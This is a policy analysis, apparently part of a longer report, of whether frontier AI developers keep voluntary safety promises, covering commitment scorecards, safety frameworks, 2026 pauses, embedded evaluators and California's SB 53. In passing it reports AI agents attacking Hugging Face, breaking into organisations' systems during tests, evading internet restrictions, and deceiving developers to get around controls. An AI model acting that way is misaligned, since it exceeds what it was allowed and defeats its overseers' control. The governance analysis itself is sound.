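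Historians disagree about why DuPont supported limits on CFCs. *There's Money in the Air* (James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, 1997) argues that the company expected to profit. CFCs were a cheap commodity with low margins, and DuPont was well placed to sell more expensive substitutes, which few customers would buy while CFCs remained available. *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (Edward Parson, 2003) rejects the popular story that DuPont supported limits because it had a substitute ready, and notes that the company had largely stopped looking for one in the early 1980s. Either way, a company that switched alone to an expensive substitute would have lost customers to rivals that still sold CFCs.

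The treaty worked well. Governments later strengthened it, and countries have since phased out about 99% of the substances it controls. Established producers also gained from it for a while. The EPA gave them production allowances based on their 1986 output, so they could charge more as supplies shrank. Congress then taxed CFCs from 1990, partly to recover these windfall profits. Limits on the pace of AI development could similarly enrich the leading companies, and the CFC tax suggests that a government can deal with this while keeping the limits.

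### How far the comparison with AI holds

The conditions that helped INPO are only partly present in AI:

| | US nuclear operators | US chemical companies | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | 26 in 2010 | About 180 in the trade association | A handful |
| Competition between them | Weak | Strong | Very strong |
| Harm from another company's accident | Could close every plant | Damages a shared reputation | Could bring strict laws, but customers can switch |
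| What outsiders can measure | Operating errors, emergency shutdowns | Toxic emissions, accidents | Results of tests that are still changing |
| Time between product generations | Decades | Years | Weeks or months |
| Existing regulator | Can close a plant | Enforces the law but not the codes | No federal licensing agency |

AI developers have an advantage in policing themselves because there are few of them. Their chief executives can meet in one room, and each can notice if another stops taking part. INPO's yearly meeting would be much harder to run for 180 companies.

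Competition is probably the biggest disadvantage for AI developers. In the 1980s American power companies mostly had local monopolies and charged prices set by state regulators. A household near Peach Bottom couldn't buy its electricity from a safer company, and a power company that spent more on training didn't lose customers to a careless one. INPO therefore never had to make companies keep a promise when breaking it would win them the market. Oil & Gas Journal raised similar doubts about copying INPO in the oil industry, where companies worry more about competition law and exposing proprietary information.

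It is also uncertain whether an accident at one AI developer would hurt the others. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill as saying that an industry's reputation and perhaps viability "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members". That is true of AI if an accident leads to a law that restricts every developer. But after a smaller accident, customers may move to a competitor, which then has less reason to help the developer that had the accident improve.

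Safety is hard to measure because a company can improve on the wrong measure. In its chapter *Changing Business as Usual*, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011) notes that BP claimed to have cut injuries and spills by about 75% since 1999. During those years an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people, and investigators found that the company had concentrated on individual injuries while neglecting the equipment and procedures that prevent disasters. The commission concluded that the offshore industry needed effective government oversight to reduce the risk of accidents enough, but that oversight alone wouldn't be sufficient. An AI developer could similarly report fewer harmful answers to users every year while the danger from its agents grows.

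A breach of the Montreal Protocol can eventually be measured in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the authorities there acted. Outsiders have no comparable way to detect an AI model that a company has trained in secret.

Even if inspectors notice a problem, they may have too little time to correct it. About 27 months passed between INPO's first warning about Peach Bottom and the shutdown, and it took another year for the company to produce an adequate plan. A reactor changes little in that time, but an AI developer could release several generations of models. An AI regulator would need its powers in place before the first warning, and it couldn't wait through three years of unsuccessful private letters before using them.

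## How AI developers behaved when promises were voluntary

King and Lenox could judge chemical companies by the toxic waste their factories released. Nobody has comparable measurements for AI developers, so researchers have mostly graded them on what they publish about themselves. The results are patchy, but they cover about three years of promises that no regulator enforced.

### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

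Sixteen companies eventually signed the eight commitments that the Biden White House first announced in July 2023. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights and report their models' limitations. They said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for evidence that each company had met each one. They accepted only material the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

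The average company met 53% of the items. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. By contrast, every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to market them.

Companies therefore seem to have kept the promises that suited them commercially and neglected the rest, but the scores don't quite prove it. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, and some signatories hardly develop models at all. The highest average, 92% for marking AI-generated audio and images, is too high because companies that make neither passed automatically. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something else that worked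 against it. The 53% is best read as the share of promises for which a company could point to some public evidence.

### The Seoul deadline

The commitments that 16 companies made in Seoul in May 2024 were easier to check than the White House ones, because each company had to publish a safety framework before the next summit in February 2025 (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). They also went further. In the extreme case, a company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below thresholds it had set in advance.

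The commitments carried no penalty for missing the deadline. When it arrived, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded all 16 companies. None got more than a B- and six got an F, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that four more companies joined later. At the end of 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed published frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies. IBM and Samsung had published narrower documents, and six companies, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, had published no framework.

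The leading American developers had all published one, though, and their rivalry matters most here. The next question is how much they had promised.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries like aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Low scores are partly to be expected in a young field, but a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most developers could have promised considerably more just by adopting commitments their rivals had already made.

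The companies lost many of the points because their promises were vague. Several wrote only that they "may consider" drastic steps such as a pause. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Some promises also got weaker between versions. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it might show vetted outsiders unredacted versions of its publications.

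In the newest grading, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts assessed nine companies on evidence up to early June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) each got a C, and no other company got above a D+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned on AI risk and that several of the graders share its concerns. Mistral, which failed, complained that the index penalizes companies that publish their models' weights. For these reasons, I wouldn't rely much on the exact grades. A more useful finding, because anyone can check it by comparing the documents, is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached danger thresholds.

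Public documents are good evidence of whether a company published what it said it would and whether it later changed the wording, but poor evidence of whether it ran a safety test as thoroughly as it claimed. The Future of Life Institute had to assume that official company reports were truthful. OpenAI came first in the White House study and second in the institute's index, and its agents attacked Hugging Face the month the index came out.

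### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote one of the clearest reciprocal clauses into its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI said when announcing the change, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks really had changed and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully add to them. It would also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. But if the rival had almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet that last condition with weak ones.

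Other companies' policies let them take rivals' models into account when judging the danger of their own. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack, so it may not apply once a competitor has released a model that can do the same. In 2025, Google DeepMind added a provision that lets it consider how much risk its model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding on a release.

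Anthropic's 2023 policy had rejected this kind of comparison. A later version, in force before the 2026 rewrite, allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's contribution to the danger would then be small. The company said that in that case it would also press the US government to regulate.

Stelling and colleagues warn that when companies measure themselves against each other, one company that lowers its standards also lowers the baseline for the rest. They also report the opposite worry from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, that a company with fixed thresholds could lose out to less careful competitors. Both worries are probably right, and a government rule that applied to every company would deal with both.

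These clauses resemble the retaliation that can get players to keep a promise in a repeated game. But they're an unreliable deterrent because a rival can't tell from "may adjust" what OpenAI would do or when.

### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

In the best-known change of this kind, Anthropic withdrew its 2023 pause pledge in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

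Anthropic applied its earlier policy in May 2025, when it put its level 3 safeguards in place for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. The safeguards were ready in time, so Anthropic released the model without breaking its promise. As far as is publicly known, the pledge never forced the company to stop.

Under version 3, Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported at the time. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In place of the pledge, the company publishes a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of safety goals and grades its own progress on them. It also publishes regular "Risk Reports" on the dangers of its models, and outsiders review some of these reports.

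Anthropic cited competition as its reason. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were racing ahead.

Critics thought Anthropic was abandoning its main promise just as the promise was about to become hard to keep. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called the industry's changes a "moving goalpost", and the institute recommended that Anthropic reverse its own. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told Time he was worried that danger could build up gradually without any single moment that sets off an alarm. The rewrite is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which made no exception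 for a company whose rivals were catching up.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that it was at least open about what it was doing. Stelling and colleagues contrast its long public explanation with the changes that xAI and Google DeepMind made without clear justification. If pausing alone would achieve little, as Gan's model suggests, a promise to do so wasn't worth much to the public.

I find the competitive argument plausible, but a company that simply wanted to keep selling new models would make the same argument, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much each motive mattered. Either way, the developer with the longest-standing pledge of this kind decided that it couldn't keep it on its own. Anthropic's rivals had never agreed to pause on the same terms, so this is evidence only about unilateral promises, and we don't know whether an agreement among all of them would have lasted longer.

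### The pauses of 2026

Within six months of the rewrite, developers did stop some of their work without waiting for their rivals. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused for two weeks part of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic had found that its own models had broken into real organizations' systems during security tests. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

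OpenAI went further in September, after an agent got around the restrictions on its internet access. The Associated Press reported that the company had announced a pause in training its most capable models until it was confident it had additional safeguards. A few days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October.

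Cancelling a release is a commercial sacrifice, so these pauses are the best evidence that a frontier developer will sometimes slow down on its own. But the companies stopped because their own systems had misbehaved in ways that exposed them to lawsuits and embarrassment, not because they were keeping a promise to each other. The August pause probably didn't set OpenAI back much, since it began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted its big training run.

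The companies have been much more cautious about pausing to slow the whole field. By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, according to the Future of Life Institute, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. Such a pause would take effect only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on identical terms they could verify. No company offered to go first, and none had defined what would trigger the pause or who would decide when it ended.

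### Embedded evaluators, promised and delivered

Anthropic has delivered a good part of its September 2026 pledge of embedded evaluators. The first evaluator it named was Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should assess an AI company while doing other significant business with it. Tom's Guide also reports that each of the two companies expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, whereas The American Conservative described the $1 billion as the price of hiring Accenture.

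The arrangement with METR in October looks more independent. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees get access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment team, except to customer data, legal matters and details of how the models are built. Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that they have company laptops and their own office space, and that Anthropic has encouraged its staff to talk to them as openly as they would to colleagues. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. The company may ask it to remove information in categories they agreed beforehand, but METR can tell readers that it has done so. METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio,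 do narrower reviews and need permission to publish.

In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it described as violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalizing contracts with assessors. It signed agreements with four organizations on 16 November, the day California sued it over the Hugging Face attack. The contracts had been in preparation for weeks, so the timing was probably a coincidence.

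Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* collects the terms, which are easier to compare in a table:

| Evaluator and company | Size or length | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Risks, incidents and company practices | No veto, but redactions in set categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential details, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
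| METR at OpenAI | Not reported | Misbehavior in one very large training run | Not reported |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not reported | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Zvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of what Altman promised. The engagements are short pilots, and the evaluators can't read the company's internal messages or talk to anyone they like. None of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, which was the main job Amodei had in mind. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, although it can disclose that OpenAI refused.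 The three dismissed researchers also regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

OpenAI may still do more. It and Transluce intend to carry out a second assessment with broader access in early 2027, and it is discussing another with METR. But the episode shows how a matched promise can fail without anybody openly breaking it. Altman endorsed the idea the day Amodei published it, when agreeing required nothing of him. The two companies never agreed on a definition of employee-like access, so each could decide for itself what the promise required. A regulator would have had to write that definition before enforcing the promise.

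Even with better access, evaluators could do everything Amodei hoped for and still approve a model that turned out to be dangerous. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from test results beyond the specific settings of the test.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, less than three weeks after Altman's pledge, the companies made a broader promise to the government. The one-page White House Accord has four layers, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

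1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. It also ensures that they don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

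The signatories also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices. They wrote that they were committed to the controls "regardless of whether this is required of companies", but left open the possibility that governments might later make them law. Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the Accord creates no new legal duties for now. Trump called it "morally binding". ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* reports that he also praised the companies for their "tremendous self-policing".

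The Accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect. Wang and colleagues recommended that governments tailor such promises to particular kinds of company, and five of the six signatories train frontier models. They also asked for precise wording and evidence that the public could check, and the Accord does worse on these. It names no common auditor or method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The auditors' reports go to the board, and none of the four layers includes a promise to publish them or requires a company to delay a model, whatever the auditor finds. A company could probably comply fully with the Accord without changing which models it releases.

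The best-documented follow-up comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, but both had promised outside evaluators before the ceremony, so it is hard to know how much the Accord contributed. It may have done harm. OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the Accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge. Zvi thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the Accord, which requires less than Altman's pledge did. If he is right, the government's involvement let OpenAI replace a harder promise with an easier one. This is only one case, but it is a reason to doubt that governments always strengthen companies' promises by bringing the companies together.

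On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered officials to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days. A law that codified the four layers would need such a definition, but the order didn't commit anyone to writing that law.

### The missing comparison

This evidence doesn't show that enforcement would have made the companies keep their promises, because nobody has observed the same companies making the same promises with a penalty attached. King and Lenox could compare members of Responsible Care with chemical companies that hadn't joined, but Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed. We therefore can't tell from their study whether signing changed what a company did, let alone whether a fine would have changed it more.

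Legislators in California and Europe were working on binding rules for most of this period, and companies that expect a law have a reason to behave well beforehand, as Segerson and Miceli's model predicts. The Future of Life Institute found that several developers published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Some of the conduct that looks voluntary may therefore be an early effect of enforcement, in which case the record overstates how well purely voluntary promises work.

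Anthropic's rewrite is hard to classify for the same reason. SB 53 had been in effect for nearly two months by then, so California could have penalized Anthropic for ignoring its old policy, but not simply for replacing it. If the state had forbidden such changes, Anthropic might have kept its pledge to pause. It might also have withdrawn the pledge before the law took effect, or never have made one that strict in 2023.

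## The text of SB 53: how a company's own policy becomes a legal duty

SB 53 holds a large AI developer to whatever its own safety framework says, so how far the government can enforce a promise depends on how the company wrote it.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53's predecessor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have gone further. It would have required developers to undergo yearly outside audits and to be able to shut a model down completely. It would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a company could have followed its own policy and still broken the law.

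Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models when smaller, specialized ones might turn out to be just as dangerous, so it could give the public a false sense of security. Companies had also lobbied against the bill. Meta, for example, argued that the requirements were too broad and could hinder innovation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025).

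After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. The next month, Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was expanding SB 53 to follow the group's "trust, but verify" approach. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the expanded bill "much narrower" than SB 1047. SB 53 has no compulsory audits, no shutdown requirement and no general ban on releasing a dangerous model. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that tech industry lobbying had weakened the bill.

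Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto, even though it too applies only to the largest models, which was his stated objection to the earlier bill. SB 53's lighter duties probably mattered more to him than that objection suggests. Other states also chose lighter duties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers state bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest proposals had failed, while more modest ones that resembled existing industry practice had become law.

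### Who has to do what

The 10^26 threshold applies as soon as a company starts training a model that it intends to be that large. The $500 million revenue threshold for large developers includes the revenue of affiliates, so a small laboratory with a high-revenue parent company counts as large. The revenue test uses the previous calendar year, so a fast-growing start-up gets some extra time before the heavier duties apply.

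Mondaq points out that the law isn't expressly limited to companies based in California, and the state will probably apply it to developers that sell their products there. Brookings estimates that it covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Brookings also claims that no current model meets the computing threshold. That is hard to reconcile with the frameworks that OpenAI and Anthropic have both published to comply with the law.

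These are the main duties:

| Duty | Who has it | When | Who sees the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and comply with a safety framework | Large developers | Review at least once a year | The public |
| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | By the time a new or substantially modified model is released | The public |
| Summarize assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
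| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | The Office of Emergency Services |
| Warn of an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours of discovery | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

A framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the company sets danger thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it reviews test results before a release, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased model weights. But the company only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject. For example, it can meet the requirement on outside evaluators by describing when it would consider using them, without committing to use any.

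In its transparency report on a particular model, a large developer must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information, but must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

A model counts as deployed only when third parties can use it. A developer can therefore use a powerful model internally for months without publishing a transparency report. Its framework must still address the risk that the model could get around the company's oversight, but the summaries of risks from internal use go only to the state, not to the public or rival developers.

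Incident reports are also exempt from public records requests. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly report with anonymized totals, so companies won't learn from it which of their rivals had an accident. The definition of a critical safety incident is also quite narrow. Losing control of a model doesn't count on its own unless someone is killed or injured. An escaped model that damaged only computers would probably count only if the damage reached catastrophic size, or if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

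### Whistleblowers

Outsiders can't see most of what happens inside an AI company, so the state will often need an employee to tell it about a breach. SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing a covered employee for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. This protection applies to reports made to the attorney general, a federal authority or an appropriate person in the company. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

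However, these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a violation of SB 53. An engineer outside the safety team who reports a danger that breaks no law may have less protection.

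The list of protected recipients doesn't include outside evaluators. This part of the law wouldn't protect a safety researcher who took a concern directly to METR rather than to a manager or the attorney general. That is a significant gap if embedded evaluators are supposed to learn from candid conversations with staff.

### What California can punish

The attorney general can seek a civil penalty from a large developer on four grounds:

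- failing to publish or send the state a compliant document
- making a false or misleading statement that the law forbids
- failing to report an incident
- failing to comply with its own framework

Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. The statute doesn't specify how to count violations, so a company that skips a promised test on three models might have committed one violation or three.

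Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, so a rival that delayed its own model because it relied on the company's promise depends on the state to act. The penalty section also names only large developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue, for example, must report incidents, but SB 53 sets no penalty if it doesn't.

The ban on materially false or misleading statements covers statements about compliance with a framework, and also anything a frontier developer, large or not, says about the catastrophic risks of its models or how it manages them. The good-faith exception requires a statement to be both honest and reasonable, so an executive who sincerely believes something without checking it may not qualify. The exception applies only to statements, so a company that fails to follow its framework can't rely on it, though the state might ask for a smaller penalty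 if the failure was an honest mistake.

SB 53 doesn't expressly let the attorney general block a release. But it preserves remedies under other laws, possibly including California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

### Federal rules that can replace part of the law

Newsom presented SB 53 as useful "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it allows federal rules to replace one of its duties.

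The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal version, and if it later fails to follow that version, it violates California law. This applies even to a guidance document with no penalty of its own, so California could end up enforcing a voluntary federal standard.

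This option covers only incident reports, which is much less than OpenAI had asked for in 2025. A developer that uses the option must still publish a framework and comply with it.

### One promise and three ways around it

Suppose a large developer's framework promises that if a model can break into well-defended computer systems on its own in at least 30% of trials, an outside team will spend four weeks trying to defeat the model's safeguards before release. A new model succeeds in 40% of trials. A rival is about to release a comparable model, and the developer doesn't want to wait.

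If the company ignores the promise and releases the model, it has probably violated SB 53. The attorney general doesn't have to show that anyone was harmed. The breach would also be fairly hard to hide, because an honest transparency report would show that the outside test hadn't happened. A false report would be a second violation. If the attorney general chooses to sue, the company would likely face a penalty of up to $1 million, or perhaps $2 million if it also lied. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of this kind of breach over its GPT-5.3-Codex model.

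The developer could instead remove the promise from its framework before releasing the model. It would have to publish the new version within 30 days, along with a justification, such as that its rival's release had made waiting pointless. The change would probably be lawful, because the state doesn't have to approve it and the statute sets no standard for a good reason. A made-up reason could still break the ban on misleading statements. Companies should expect to amend their frameworks anyway, and the National Law Review advises them to treat the framework as a "living governance document".

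The statute doesn't settle which version of a framework counts between the day a developer changes it and the day it publishes the change. A developer might change its framework on 1 March, release the model on 2 March and publish the change on 31 March. The attorney general could argue that the company had to comply with its published framework, which on 2 March still promised the test. The company could reply that the law gives it 30 days to publish changes. However, the developer would struggle to write an honest transparency report on 2 March without revealing the change.

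The developer could also have avoided the problem by writing that it "may seek outside testing where appropriate". Releasing the model without a test would then probably break no promise that the state could enforce. The attorney general might argue that such an empty statement doesn't describe an approach to outside evaluation, especially since courts must interpret the statute liberally. That argument could succeed against a framework with no danger thresholds, but is less likely to succeed against one that leaves outside testing to the company's judgment, because legislators didn't require any particular amount of it.

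Existing frameworks mix firm and vague wording. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, and it says only that it "may" seek input from outside experts. The framework defines three tiers of hacking ability but attaches no specific safeguard to any of them. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to the decision to release a model.

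### What rivals gain and why they may promise less

SB 53 helps the rival in the example most if the developer would otherwise have broken its promise in secret. The rival can read the transparency report or the amended framework and respond with its next model. That makes retaliation a better deterrent, unless the developer has already used its head start to win the market. But if the promise was vague, the rival gains little beyond a warning not to rely on that promise.

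The same law gives each developer a reason to promise less. Two companies might normally run a four-week test, though only one has committed to it in its framework. If both skip the test during a busy month, only the company that promised it has broken a commitment. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise including as few firm commitments as possible in the framework.

This incentive may not be very strong. Firm promises can still attract customers and recruits, and a penalty too small to make a company keep an expensive promise is unlikely to stop it from making one. But a court might treat a broken written promise as evidence under another law, where the company could have more to lose.

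### Separate documents for the state and the public

Anthropic and OpenAI have each responded to SB 53 by writing a second policy. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and Europe (OpenAI, 2026). It kept its older Preparedness Framework as the basis of its approach, which includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". California can clearly enforce the new frameworks but probably can't enforce the older policies.

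There are innocent explanations for this. Anthropic's voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" to mean dangers such as existential threats, which are far more severe than SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. OpenAI's voluntary framework doesn't depend on a legal threshold for computing power. Anthropic says its compliance framework also assesses cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, neither of which has its own threshold in the voluntary policy, so the compliance documents aren't simply weaker copies.

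But Anthropic's clearest reciprocal commitment is in the voluntary document, version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026). If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make a convincing case that they have contained catastrophic risk, it promises to match or exceed those competitors' overall protection against risk, and to delay its own models until it can. Unless the compliance framework repeats this promise, California probably couldn't penalize Anthropic for breaking it. SB 53 may still make the promise more useful, because competitors' transparency reports could provide some of the evidence Anthropic needs.

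SB 53 could still apply to the voluntary policies in some cases. If Anthropic falsely claimed to have followed its Responsible Scaling Policy, it could violate the ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. The attorney general could also argue that the policy is itself a "frontier AI framework", which the statute defines as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. The policy arguably fits that definition whatever Anthropic calls it. Anthropic would probably point to a footnote in which it says that it addresses SB 53's definitions in separate documents.

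This uncertainty also applies to the pause pledge that Anthropic withdrew in February 2026. By then, Anthropic had named a different document as its SB 53 framework, so the state might have had trouble penalizing it even for openly breaking the pledge. The previous December, Anthropic had praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies couldn't "quietly" abandon their transparency practices. Anthropic withdrew the pause pledge publicly, but the law gave the company little reason to keep it.

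### Changes since January 2026

Anthropic revised its voluntary policy four more times between April and July 2026, tightening some commitments and loosening others. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In July it stopped guaranteeing fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance and instead promised them to at least 200 employees. The same revision required Anthropic to disclose when it had redacted the public version.

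Anthropic's voluntary policy is stricter than SB 53 in some respects. Anthropic promises to publish changes by the day they take effect, whereas OpenAI's compliance framework uses the 30 days the law allows. Anthropic also commits to a roughly yearly outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. So Anthropic still seems to make firm promises, but most of them are in a document that the state would struggle to enforce.

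The fuller frameworks that developers published as legal deadlines approached still had "weak teeth", according to the Future of Life Institute. Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who makes the final decision. Companies that wanted to satisfy SB 53 with minimal legal risk might well write long frameworks with few firm commitments. But many frameworks were vague before the law took effect, and companies were also preparing for European rules, so it is hard to say how much SB 53 changed.

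California may soon set more of the requirements itself. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 the state released recommendations for new legislation, including safety and security standards and ongoing oversight of developers. If legislators made such standards compulsory, a vague framework would no longer protect a developer, because the state could enforce the standards directly.

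## Other laws and bills compared: who sets the standard, who checks it and what a breach costs

SB 53 can't make a developer promise more than it wants to. Legislators elsewhere have kept much of California's design but added stronger checks, and some have proposed that someone other than the developer set the standard.

### New York, Illinois and the people who check

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed a much stricter version in June 2025, which would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The amending text from the New York State Senate requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement,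 comply with" and publish its own framework, much as in California. The maximum penalty is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

New York still improves on SB 53 in two ways. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days, and it puts a new office in charge of implementing the law, within the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. California divides that work between an emergency-management agency and the attorney general. Staff who deal with AI companies all year are more likely to notice a breach, so New York's expected penalty could be higher even where the fine is the same.

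Illinois's SB 315 adds an independent audit every year from 2028, which California had proposed in SB 1047 and then dropped. An auditor who compares a company's conduct with its framework can catch a skipped test, but can do little if the framework never required the test. Outside certification had no measurable effect on average in the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, where each company also set its own targets.

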